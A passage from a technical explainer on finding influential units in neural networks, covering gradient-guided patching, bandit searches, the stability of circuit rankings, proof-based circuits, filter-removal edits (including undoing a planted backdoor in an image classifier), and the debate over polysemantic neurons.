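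Calibration also takes time that an experimenter could spend on exact measurements. Zhang and colleagues project that, in the settings where the correction helped, it would make up for that time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 100 prompts, verify-more was better in every setting.

They also tried using the calibration to decide which heads to measure exactly on later prompts. With 16 measurements per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, the error on the name task was 12% lower than with verify-more on Qwen3 but 29% higher on Qwen2.5. On factual completion it was higher on both models. Where learning helped at this budget, it broke even after between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts, including results for a second version that learns from estimated curvature. The size of the gradient estimate is evidently a good guide to which heads to measure, and using past errors improves on it only sometimes.

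Zhang and colleagues tested only language models on controlled tasks, and they note that accuracy and the computing resources needed vary with the task, the budget and the hardware. Their estimates describe units one at a time and do not show how the units work together. The pilot correction needs only first derivatives and exact runs, so it could also be tried on the filters of an image classifier, though it is unknown whether the errors there share a sign.

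### Gradients and bandits

Guided-AP and a standard bandit both select which units to measure exactly, but only Guided-AP starts with an estimate for every unit. In one of Gemma's layers, a bandit would need 14,336 runs just to test each neuron once, while Guided-AP uses 256 in total. On a single prompt, one run gives a neuron's exact effect, so once a bandit had tested every neuron, further runs would add no information.

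A bandit uses its earlier results to choose what to measure next. On a single prompt, Guided-AP chooses without using measured effects. It picks its pilot at random within each group and makes the other measurements in the order of the gradient estimates. The difference matters little on one prompt, but over many images a bandit can save runs by dropping weak filters early.

Kramár and colleagues came close to directly comparing attribution patching with a bandit. One of the alternatives they tested works in phases, much like a simple bandit. Each phase patches every unit not yet fully measured on one new pair of prompts, ranks these units by their average effect so far, and measures the leaders on all the pairs. With 10,000 units and 120 pairs, the first phase would take about 20,000 runs, half for patching the units on the new pair and half for measuring the leaders. Attribution patching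 estimates the effect of every unit on all 120 pairs in 360 passes. As these counts would suggest, it found the important units with less computation. The phased method was cruder than successive rejects or the top-k algorithms, but any bandit that starts without estimates must first patch every unit.

The gradient screen suggested earlier could leave a bandit only a few candidates to compare, but a saturated unit, like the one in the worked example, would never reach the bandit. A safer combination keeps all the units and uses the gradient to reduce the noise. For each filter,

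average effect = average gradient estimate over all images + average of (exact effect − gradient estimate).

The first term takes one forward and one backward pass per image for all filters together, so the bandit needs exact runs only to estimate the second term. Statisticians call this a control variate. If a filter's exact and estimated effects have equal variance across images and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times that of the exact effect, so about a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

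The Guided-AP results suggest that this could work. In all six combinations of model and task, using the 1,600 calibration measurements to correct the gradient gave an error 6 to 15 times smaller than averaging the measured effects directly. Part of the difference arose because Zhang and colleagues favoured prompts with large estimates, which distorts a direct average. But neither they nor Kramár and colleagues ran a bandit on the differences between exact and estimated effects.

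Such a search could choose filters adaptively, but it would have to draw the images for each filter at random. Otherwise it could repeat the mistake that spoiled the averages on Qwen2.5. With random images, a poor gradient estimate would not bias the result. A saturated filter would need as many exact runs as it does now, but it would stay in the search.

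## How much the ranking changes with inputs and settings

Repeating a search for influential units with new inputs or slightly different settings may produce a different ranking. Most of the evidence on how well such rankings agree comes from language models, where researchers usually rank edges instead of units. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The highest-ranked edges make up a circuit, the part of the network that the researcher proposes is responsible for a behaviour.

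The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two searches each name ten filters and eight are the same, there are 12 different filters, and the index is 8/12, or 0.67. Two lists of equal length with an index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their items, so an index of 0.8 means they share 89%. Replacing an item at the bottom of a list with a different one affects the index as much as replacing one at the top. The index is also low whenever the lists differ greatly in length. Ten filters that all appear on a list of 200 give an index of only 0.05.

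### Effects that vary from input to input

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's effect as a random variable because it depends on both the input and the contrasting input that supplies the replacement value. They computed exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small, which avoided errors from gradient estimates. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

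Variation across inputs can make it hard to identify a stable circuit from a limited sample, but how hard depends on how close the edges' scores are to one another. If the standard deviation of an edge's score is half its mean, an average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell the edge from one half as strong, but not from one that is 2% weaker. The list of top edges becomes unstable when its cutoff falls among edges with nearly equal scores, and these near-ties also make a bandit search longer.

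Méloux and colleagues tested how much whole circuits change by running a gradient-based search on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, drawn with replacement. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. In the year task, the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt.

| Model and task | Resampled data | New data | Paraphrased prompts |
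|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, name task | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, name task | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, year task | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, year task | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
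| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The overlaps in the first two columns of results differ more than expected, since the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size. The datasets probably differed in size or content. On the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new data. At least some of the instability therefore comes from circuits that did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

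Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. On the name task, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruct model and got circuits of 3 to 12 edges. The index between one of these circuits and the typical one was 0.07, which corresponds to one shared edge out of 14 in the two combined. Two other combinations selected the same six edges, but the circuit's error was 69% with one and 82% with the other, presumably because the two combinations replaced the values of the remaining edges differently.

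Varying many settings at once on the year task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, 44 appeared in at least half of them, and four appeared in more than 80%. The circuits therefore drew on a small pool of edges but differed in which ones they included. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses such frequencies to sort edges into a stable core, edges that depend on the settings, and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings were tried. If nine settings out of ten used zero ablation, an edge that matters only under zero ablation would look stable.

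### One mechanism or several

Low overlap between the lists could mean that the search is noisy, that the network has several interchangeable routes to the same answer, or that it handles different inputs in different ways. The lists alone aren't enough to tell which, so an experimenter has to test the circuit found under one condition under another.

Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in five Pythia models using a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. In each model, they ran the search three times on each of four sets of words, from rarer to more common, and three times on a mixed set. Circuits from repeated searches on the same set had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. The overlap between circuits from different sets was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower, so most of the variation came from repeating the search,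 not from the type of word.

Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared for only one set of words and added them to the core that all five conditions shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other sets was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own set. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit. They conclude that the search was picking among different sets of edges that carry out the same computation.

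Their test can also detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, and used ablation to confirm that six of them used different components for each rule. In those six, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

In the largest Pythia model, the circuits for rarer and more common words were not fully interchangeable, so calling them one mechanism would overstate their similarity. The rare-word circuits reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but the common-word circuits reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges.

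Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found by contrast that circuits depended on how the prompt was worded. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can word the same task in countless ways. Training a sparse model, in which most weights are set to zero, tends to shrink circuits but did not solve the problem. On a task about closing quotation marks, the overlap between patterns was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the most comparable dense one.

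The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing does not necessarily contradict this split. They averaged effects over many prompts, and an average over a mixture of patterns can be stable even if the network handles each pattern differently. They also did not paraphrase the subject–verb task, where the split in GPT-2 small was clear. The copying experiment doesn't contradict the split either, because it changed the words but not the pattern.

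There is stronger evidence that searches select different circuits for different sentence patterns than that the patterns need different circuits. Wu and colleagues give one example of a circuit that failed to transfer. For "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With only the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" active, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher. Transfer in the other direction mostly worked. One sentence needs a singular verb and the other a plural one, so this difference, rather than the sentence pattern, may explain the failure.

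Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about variation between random samples of prompts, which they reduce with a new scoring method. The method that Méloux and colleagues mainly used multiplies an edge's total change in activity by its average gradient along a path. The new method uses conductance instead. In tests with four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, its circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as the older method's, but they did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better.

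They also argue that variation between single prompts is largely benign. By this they mean variation in a circuit's score, not in its edges. The score compares how far the circuit's output moves between two contrasting prompts with how far the full model's output moves:

|1 − circuit's change / model's change|.

If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 20, which looks very bad even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts where the model's own change was close to zero. This is a good reason not to average such ratios over prompts, but it doesn't affect the finding that an edge's exact effect varies from input to input.

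### When the settings change what the circuit does

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) challenges the idea that different circuits reflect one mechanism. Mahale combined seven kinds of setting, all taken from published software, on the name task in GPT-2 small and obtained 7,561 circuits. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Pairs of circuits behaved the same way about 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.015). The circuits most often placed the behaviour in early layers (41%) and next most often in late layers (28%).

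Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a third had only 10. A 10-edge circuit can't overlap more than 5% with one of 200 edges, the median size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still pointed to different parts of the network.

The conclusions depended most on the choice of output metric and hardly at all on the random choice of prompts. Just over half of the circuits came from a metric that measures the damage caused by removing a circuit. Such circuits may be necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient for it, so there is little reason to expect them to behave alike when run alone. In the copying experiment, by contrast, every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

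The two results are therefore compatible. Circuits with different edges can reproduce the same behaviour, and circuits chosen by different criteria may do different things. A more direct test would vary the settings used to find circuits, select circuits of equal size that reproduce the behaviour, and check whether they still agree on new prompts.

### What a bandit's confidence interval leaves out

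The confidence intervals in a bandit search cover the error from sampling a limited number of images from one distribution, with one replacement value and one output metric, but not the effect of changing any of these. Suppose that silencing filter A lowers the zebra score by 0.06 on daytime photographs and by 0.02 on night-time ones, while silencing filter B lowers it by 0.04 on both. If 80% of the photographs are daytime ones, A's average effect is 0.052 and A ranks first. If only 30% are, A's average effect is 0.032 and B ranks first. More runs on the first set of photographs would make the experimenter more certain that A ranks first there, but wouldn't reveal that B ranks first on the second set.

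The ranking also changes with the replacement value. An experimenter can repeat the search for each value, or search once and recheck the top-ranked filters under the other values. Rechecking takes fewer runs but will miss any filter that the first search dropped because it matters only under another value.

Checking stability also reduces the advantage of adaptive search. In the thousand-filter example, an exhaustive search takes 5 million runs and produces a table of every filter's effect on every image. The experimenter can then rank the filters on each of 100 bootstrap samples from the table without running the network again. An adaptive search produces only a few results for the filters it drops early. Four fresh searches at 1.5 million runs each would take 6 million runs, more than the exhaustive search. Storing and reusing results would keep the total below 5 million, but adaptive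 search would still save fewer runs with each repeat.

### Circuits with a proof

Instead of relying on sampling, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's logits stay within a set tolerance of the full network's for every image in a small region, such as all the images made by changing each pixel of a photograph by up to a fixed amount. They place the network and a copy of the circuit side by side and feed both the same image. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then bounds the difference between their logits. The search considers units one at a time and removes each one if the proof still holds without it.

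The table compares this method with an ordinary search that only checks sampled images. The proven circuits always stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and the last column shows how often the ordinary search's circuits did.

| Dataset | Units | Ordinary search | Search with proof | Ordinary circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | filters | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
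| MNIST digits | neurons | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | filters | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet runway images | filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. A similar proof shows that a circuit stays accurate when the removed units take any replacement values that some image in the region could produce. On CIFAR-10, only 46% of circuits found with zero ablation and 33% of those found with mean ablation passed this test.

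These results are strong evidence that agreement on sampled images can break down after small changes. But the proofs apply only to regions around particular images, and these networks are small. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. On Inception-v3, a far larger network, the same search would have to attempt a proof for each of 17,216 filters.

A proof also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is unique. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines six units by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and the output always equals the input x₂. One unit passes on x₂, so it can produce the output alone. Two other units compute x₁ and the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and together they also produce x₂. Both circuits match the network on every input, and removing any unit from either would break the match. They have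 no units in common, so their Jaccard index is 0.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a limited number of changes to the dataset won't alter the circuit. It uses 1,000 random deletions from the dataset to estimate how likely each component is to be selected. It includes only components whose probability exceeds a threshold and leaves borderline ones undecided. In ImageNet tests with 40 repeats on each of 100 classes, the certified circuits were more stable than ordinary ones. Some of that stability comes from leaving the hardest cases undecided, which is reasonable when the data can't settle them.

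### Reporting a ranking

A report of influential units should give each unit's effect with a confidence interval, and state the images, the output metric and the replacement value behind it. It should also show how the ranking changes when the experimenter resamples the images or uses another reasonable replacement value. For a zebra classifier, three lines of such a report might look like this, with invented numbers:

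| Filter | Effect on the zebra logit (95% interval) | Resamples with the filter in the top ten | Rank with mean ablation | Rank with resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) | 100 of 100 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.31 (0.26 to 0.36) | 71 of 100 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) | 64 of 100 | 10 | 38 |

Filter A is clearly important. Filter B is close to the cutoff, so its place in the top ten depends on the sample of images. Filter C's rank depends mostly on the replacement value, and its narrow confidence interval does not reflect that dependence.

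For whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap resamples and, tentatively, an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations in their table passes. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of the searches select. A fixed threshold for overlap would reject circuits that differ only in interchangeable edges, so it makes sense to report overlap along with a test of whether each circuit works under the other conditions.

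The report also needs a test on images not used in the search, because the largest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high by chance. Suppose 1,000 filters have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.007, as it would with 5,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will be about 0.023, more than three standard errors above zero. On new images, that filter's average effect would be around zero. Silencing the top-ranked filters on new images would reveal such overestimates, ideally with random filters from the same layers as a control.

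## From an influential unit to an explanation

Even a ranking that holds up on new images and under other replacement values gives only filter numbers and effect sizes, so finding out what the top filters do takes further work. The ranking mainly helps an analyst decide which filters to study. Nobody can study all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, and Ghorbani and Zou complain that people often visualize neurons at random without knowing which are worth investigating.

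### What the top filters respond to

Ghorbani and Zou examined the highest-ranked filter in each of seven layers of Inception-v3. For each filter, they collected the photographs that raised or lowered its activity the most. They also generated artificial images by adjusting the pixels of a random image to push the filter's activity as far as possible. The early filters distinguished white from black and vertical stripes from smooth surfaces. Later ones responded to how colourful or crowded a picture was.

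They then searched for filters that mattered to a single class. They measured recall, the share of that class's images that the network labels correctly, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. In all four classes they present (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recall while overall accuracy held steady. One of the critical zebra filters responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one filter responded to dumbbell-like shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding them.

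The steady overall accuracy rules out broad damage, but it is weak evidence that the filters serve only one class. Heavy damage to a few of the 1,000 classes would hardly change the average, so the zebra filters could also matter to a few other striped classes, such as tigers. The search had also excluded the filters most likely to cause general damage, about 3,400 of them.

The arms filter on the short list suggests that the network recognizes dumbbells partly by the people lifting them, so it might miss one lying on the floor. An ablation score alone would not have suggested this, and although a picture might have, it would not have shown that the filter affects the answer.

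### Repairing a network by removing filters

Ghorbani and Zou also used their scores to repair the SqueezeNet model that classifies faces by gender. They measured its accuracy on a set of faces with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and looked for the filters with the most negative Shapley values. Removing these filters, without retraining, raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the original celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

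The averages suggest a simpler explanation than a few faulty filters. Accuracy on Black women rose by 27.2 points, which raises the average of four equal groups by 6.8 points, the whole increase from 84.9% to 91.7%. But accuracy on white women also improved substantially, so accuracy on men must have fallen by about as much. The edit may mainly have made the network more likely to answer "female", which an engineer could also achieve by lowering the threshold for that answer. Comparing the two fixes would show whether these filters had a special role in the bias. The comparison also needs new faces, since Ghorbani and Zou chose the filters by their effect on these faces and mention no separate test set.

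Shah and colleagues used COAR's regression scores to choose which filters to remove. They took a few target images whose labels they wanted to change and some reference images whose labels they wanted to keep. For each filter, they calculated

t = (mean score on targets − mean score on references) / √( s²_T/n_T + s²_R/n_R ),

where s² is the variance of the filter's scores in each group and n is the number of images. Filters with a large positive t support the target answers much more than the reference answers, so removing them damages mainly the targets. Removing those with a large negative t helps the targets.

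The goal of one experiment was to make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence". Removing eight of its 22,720 filters cut accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% without affecting the other classes. The edit also worked on sketches and other unusual versions of the images.

In another experiment, they planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's answers. They added a blue square to half of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on the result. Adding the square to test images then lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, they found 25 filters to remove, about 1% of the total. Removing them raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on normal images by no more than one point.

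### What a successful edit proves

An edit tests the causal prediction that removing certain filters will change some answers and leave others alone. The backdoor edit passed a demanding version of this test, because removing filters chosen using ten pairs of images corrected most of the errors across the test set. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show how the network detects the square. Shah and colleagues also knew the trigger, whereas someone who didn't suspect a backdoor would have had no pairs to compare.

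An edit that corrects a network's mistake may not reveal what caused it. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and removing three filters corrected the label. Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set in this way, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in accuracy. It is unlikely that every mistake has its own faulty filters. A network of this size has almost two trillion sets of three filters, so for many photographs, removing some set will correct the label even if no filter is at fault. But in the pen example, the images whose scores changed most also showed pen-like objects, so the three filters probably had something to do with pens.

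An edit can also block one cause of a failure and leave others in place. Ghorbani and Zou removed 16 filters from Inception-v3 to stop an attack that makes tiny changes to an image so that the network gives it a label the attacker chose. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and attacks designed on other networks succeeded 37% less often on average. But Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack against the edited network.

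Shah and colleagues say that removing components is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and that they wanted to find out whether their scores were useful for choosing edits.

### From importance to function

Ranking units by importance doesn't show what they compute. In the three-unit network described earlier, C had the highest score, but it might only have passed on what A and B detected. An analyst who studied C alone would then learn little about how the network finds stripes.

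The usual reply is to combine the ranking with other evidence. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron in a language model can be said to stand for "blue" if it is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing its activity moves the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. For the zebra filter, ablation provides part of the causal evidence, and the five images that activate it most show that it responds to diagonal stripes. But those images can't show that it is inactive when there are no stripes, because they include only its strongest responses.

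An experimenter could test the arms filter by editing photographs. For example, painting out the arms in a photograph of a dumbbell might lower the dumbbell logit by 1.0. The experimenter then runs the edited photograph again with the filter held at its value from the original. If the logit now falls by only 0.3, about 70% of the effect of the arms passes through this filter. If it still falls by 1.0, the arms affect the logit in this photograph through other parts of the network, though the filter may still respond to them.

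### Selectivity and importance

How selectively a unit responds to a class is only a partial guide to what the unit does, though it seems quicker to measure. Taken together, the 2018 ablation studies by Morcos and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues showed that selectivity predicts damage to the worst-affected class much better than it predicts overall damage. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, David Bau and colleagues (2020) likewise found that removing a few units from a scene classifier could badly damage its performance on a single class.

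The arms filter points to another weakness of class selectivity. A network can recognize a class by a combination of features, none of which is unique to that class. Arms appear in photographs of many classes, so a search by selectivity would probably give the filter a low score and miss it, even though it matters for dumbbells. A search by class-specific effect can find such a filter.

### Can people read the pictures?

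"Crowdedness" is Ghorbani and Zou's own description of the images that activate a filter. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested how well such images help people predict a filter's behaviour. They used InceptionV1, an earlier relative of Inception-v3, and treated each filter as a unit. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a new photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

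Some participants saw generated images as references and others saw photographs that strongly activated the unit. The experts were two of the researchers.

| Reference images | Crowdsourced participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing alone would give a score of 50%. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 67% means that they knew the answer in about 34% of trials, compared with 20% for those who saw no references. The pictures helped only a little, even though Zimmermann and colleagues had placed the patches where they made the largest possible difference to the unit's activity. The generated images were also no better than ordinary photographs. Their supporters had expected them to isolate what causes a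 unit to respond, whereas photographs can mislead because features such as dog eyes and dog faces usually appear together.

This is good evidence against trusting a label just because the pictures look convincing. But the units were a random sample, and important ones might be easier to understand. The same task could test a label directly. If "crowdedness" is a good description of a filter, people who are given that label should predict the filter's response to new photographs better than people who aren't.

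### Finding a fact and changing it

Causal tracing is a form of patching that adds noise to a language model's prompt, then restores parts of the model's internal activity to see which ones let it recall a fact again. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the location that causal tracing identified for a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit to change that fact.

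A successful edit is poor evidence of where a network stores or computes something, because the edit only has to act somewhere along the route to the output, which need not be where the network does the original computation. For example, adding a large constant to a classifier's zebra logit will make it call every photograph a zebra, but this reveals nothing about how it recognizes zebras.

The objection applies less to ablation edits. Shah and colleagues estimated the effect of removing filters and then removed them, so they used the same kind of intervention to measure and to edit. Causal tracing, by contrast, restores activity, while the edits that Hase and colleagues studied rewrite weights to produce a new answer.

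More recent work suggests that locating a unit helps more with editing when the researcher also knows what the unit influences. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a language model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

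### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron may have more than one function. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron near the end of ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Silencing this one to stop the network from recognizing lipstick might also make it worse at recognizing wild boars. A ranking by average effect would combine the neuron's two roles in one number.

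The standard explanation is superposition. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. If few features are present in any one input, the network can give each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons, with little interference. The layer can then represent more features than it has neurons, but each neuron helps represent several of them.

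Many researchers therefore replace neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a layer's activity x into a longer list of features,

f = g( W(x − b) ),

and then reconstructs x from that list. Here W and b are learned, g is a simple nonlinear function, and training keeps most features at zero on any one input. Each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied the method to an image classifier in 2024, and its findings include features that separate the meanings of some polysemantic neurons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described moving beyond individual neurons as the consensus in October 2026.

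A bandit could search learned features the same way it searches filters, but it would have more arms. The features also reconstruct the layer's activity imperfectly, so ablating them one by one would never test the part they leave out.

Arora and colleagues challenge one argument for learned features, that they produce smaller circuits. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, using the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs as the metric m. They kept the highest-scoring units, set the rest to their means and calculated

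faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated)).

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's average logit difference. Ablating only the circuit also destroyed the behaviour.

Earlier comparisons measured a layer's output after a matrix had mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced a gradient method that used ten backward passes with a more accurate one that used a single pass. With that change, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of learned features.

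This is strong evidence that a search for influential neurons can produce a short list, at least for a simple grammatical task, but it doesn't show that each neuron on the list has only one meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars could belong to a very small circuit for recognizing lipstick.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. One of the essay's main examples is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped make it a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts.

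An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the argument for the mixed reading. If the neuron detected something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, it should also respond to other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets, but researchers had found that it responded only to cats and cars.

Cammarata says the shared feature is a pointed V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. The older test was sound, but researchers had tried the wrong shared feature. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata later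 revised the essay to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. Testing the neuron on plain V shapes, and on cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V, would help show how much of its response depends on the shape alone.

The essay also includes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. A "neuron pole" is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to another can count as two poles with one job each. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

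In 2023, Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. The sampling error is only about four points, so sample size is not the main uncertainty. The tools have changed, and the result depends on what counts as one meaning. Mowshowitz warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90%, which also comes from a different model.

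Much of the disagreement is about that definition. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself" as well, and counts this as one meaning with offshoots. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. For an intervention, the label matters less than which inputs the neuron affects the output on. Silencing this neuron could change how the model handles both "diy" and "do it yourself", whether they count as one meaning or two.

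Even if a neuron has several meanings, the strength of its response may show which one applies to a given input. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce activity in ranges that overlap little. If the ResNet-50 neuron had an activity of 2 to 3 on lipstick and 5 to 7 on wild boars, an engineer could suppress its response to lipstick by silencing it only when its activity was between 2 and 3. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the inputs that activate a neuron and describes each group separately. These descriptions predicted the neuron's activity better than single descriptions did, but this tests what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

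The case that learned features are the only suitable units is therefore weaker, but neurons with clear meanings would not be enough to explain a network. Nanda notes that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. Rankings have a similar limitation because they score units one at a time. In a zebra classifier, the stripe filter might raise the zebra score only when another filter detects the outline of a horse. Knowing what each filter detects and where it ranks would not be enough to predict how the network would label a striped sofa without also knowing how the two filters work together.
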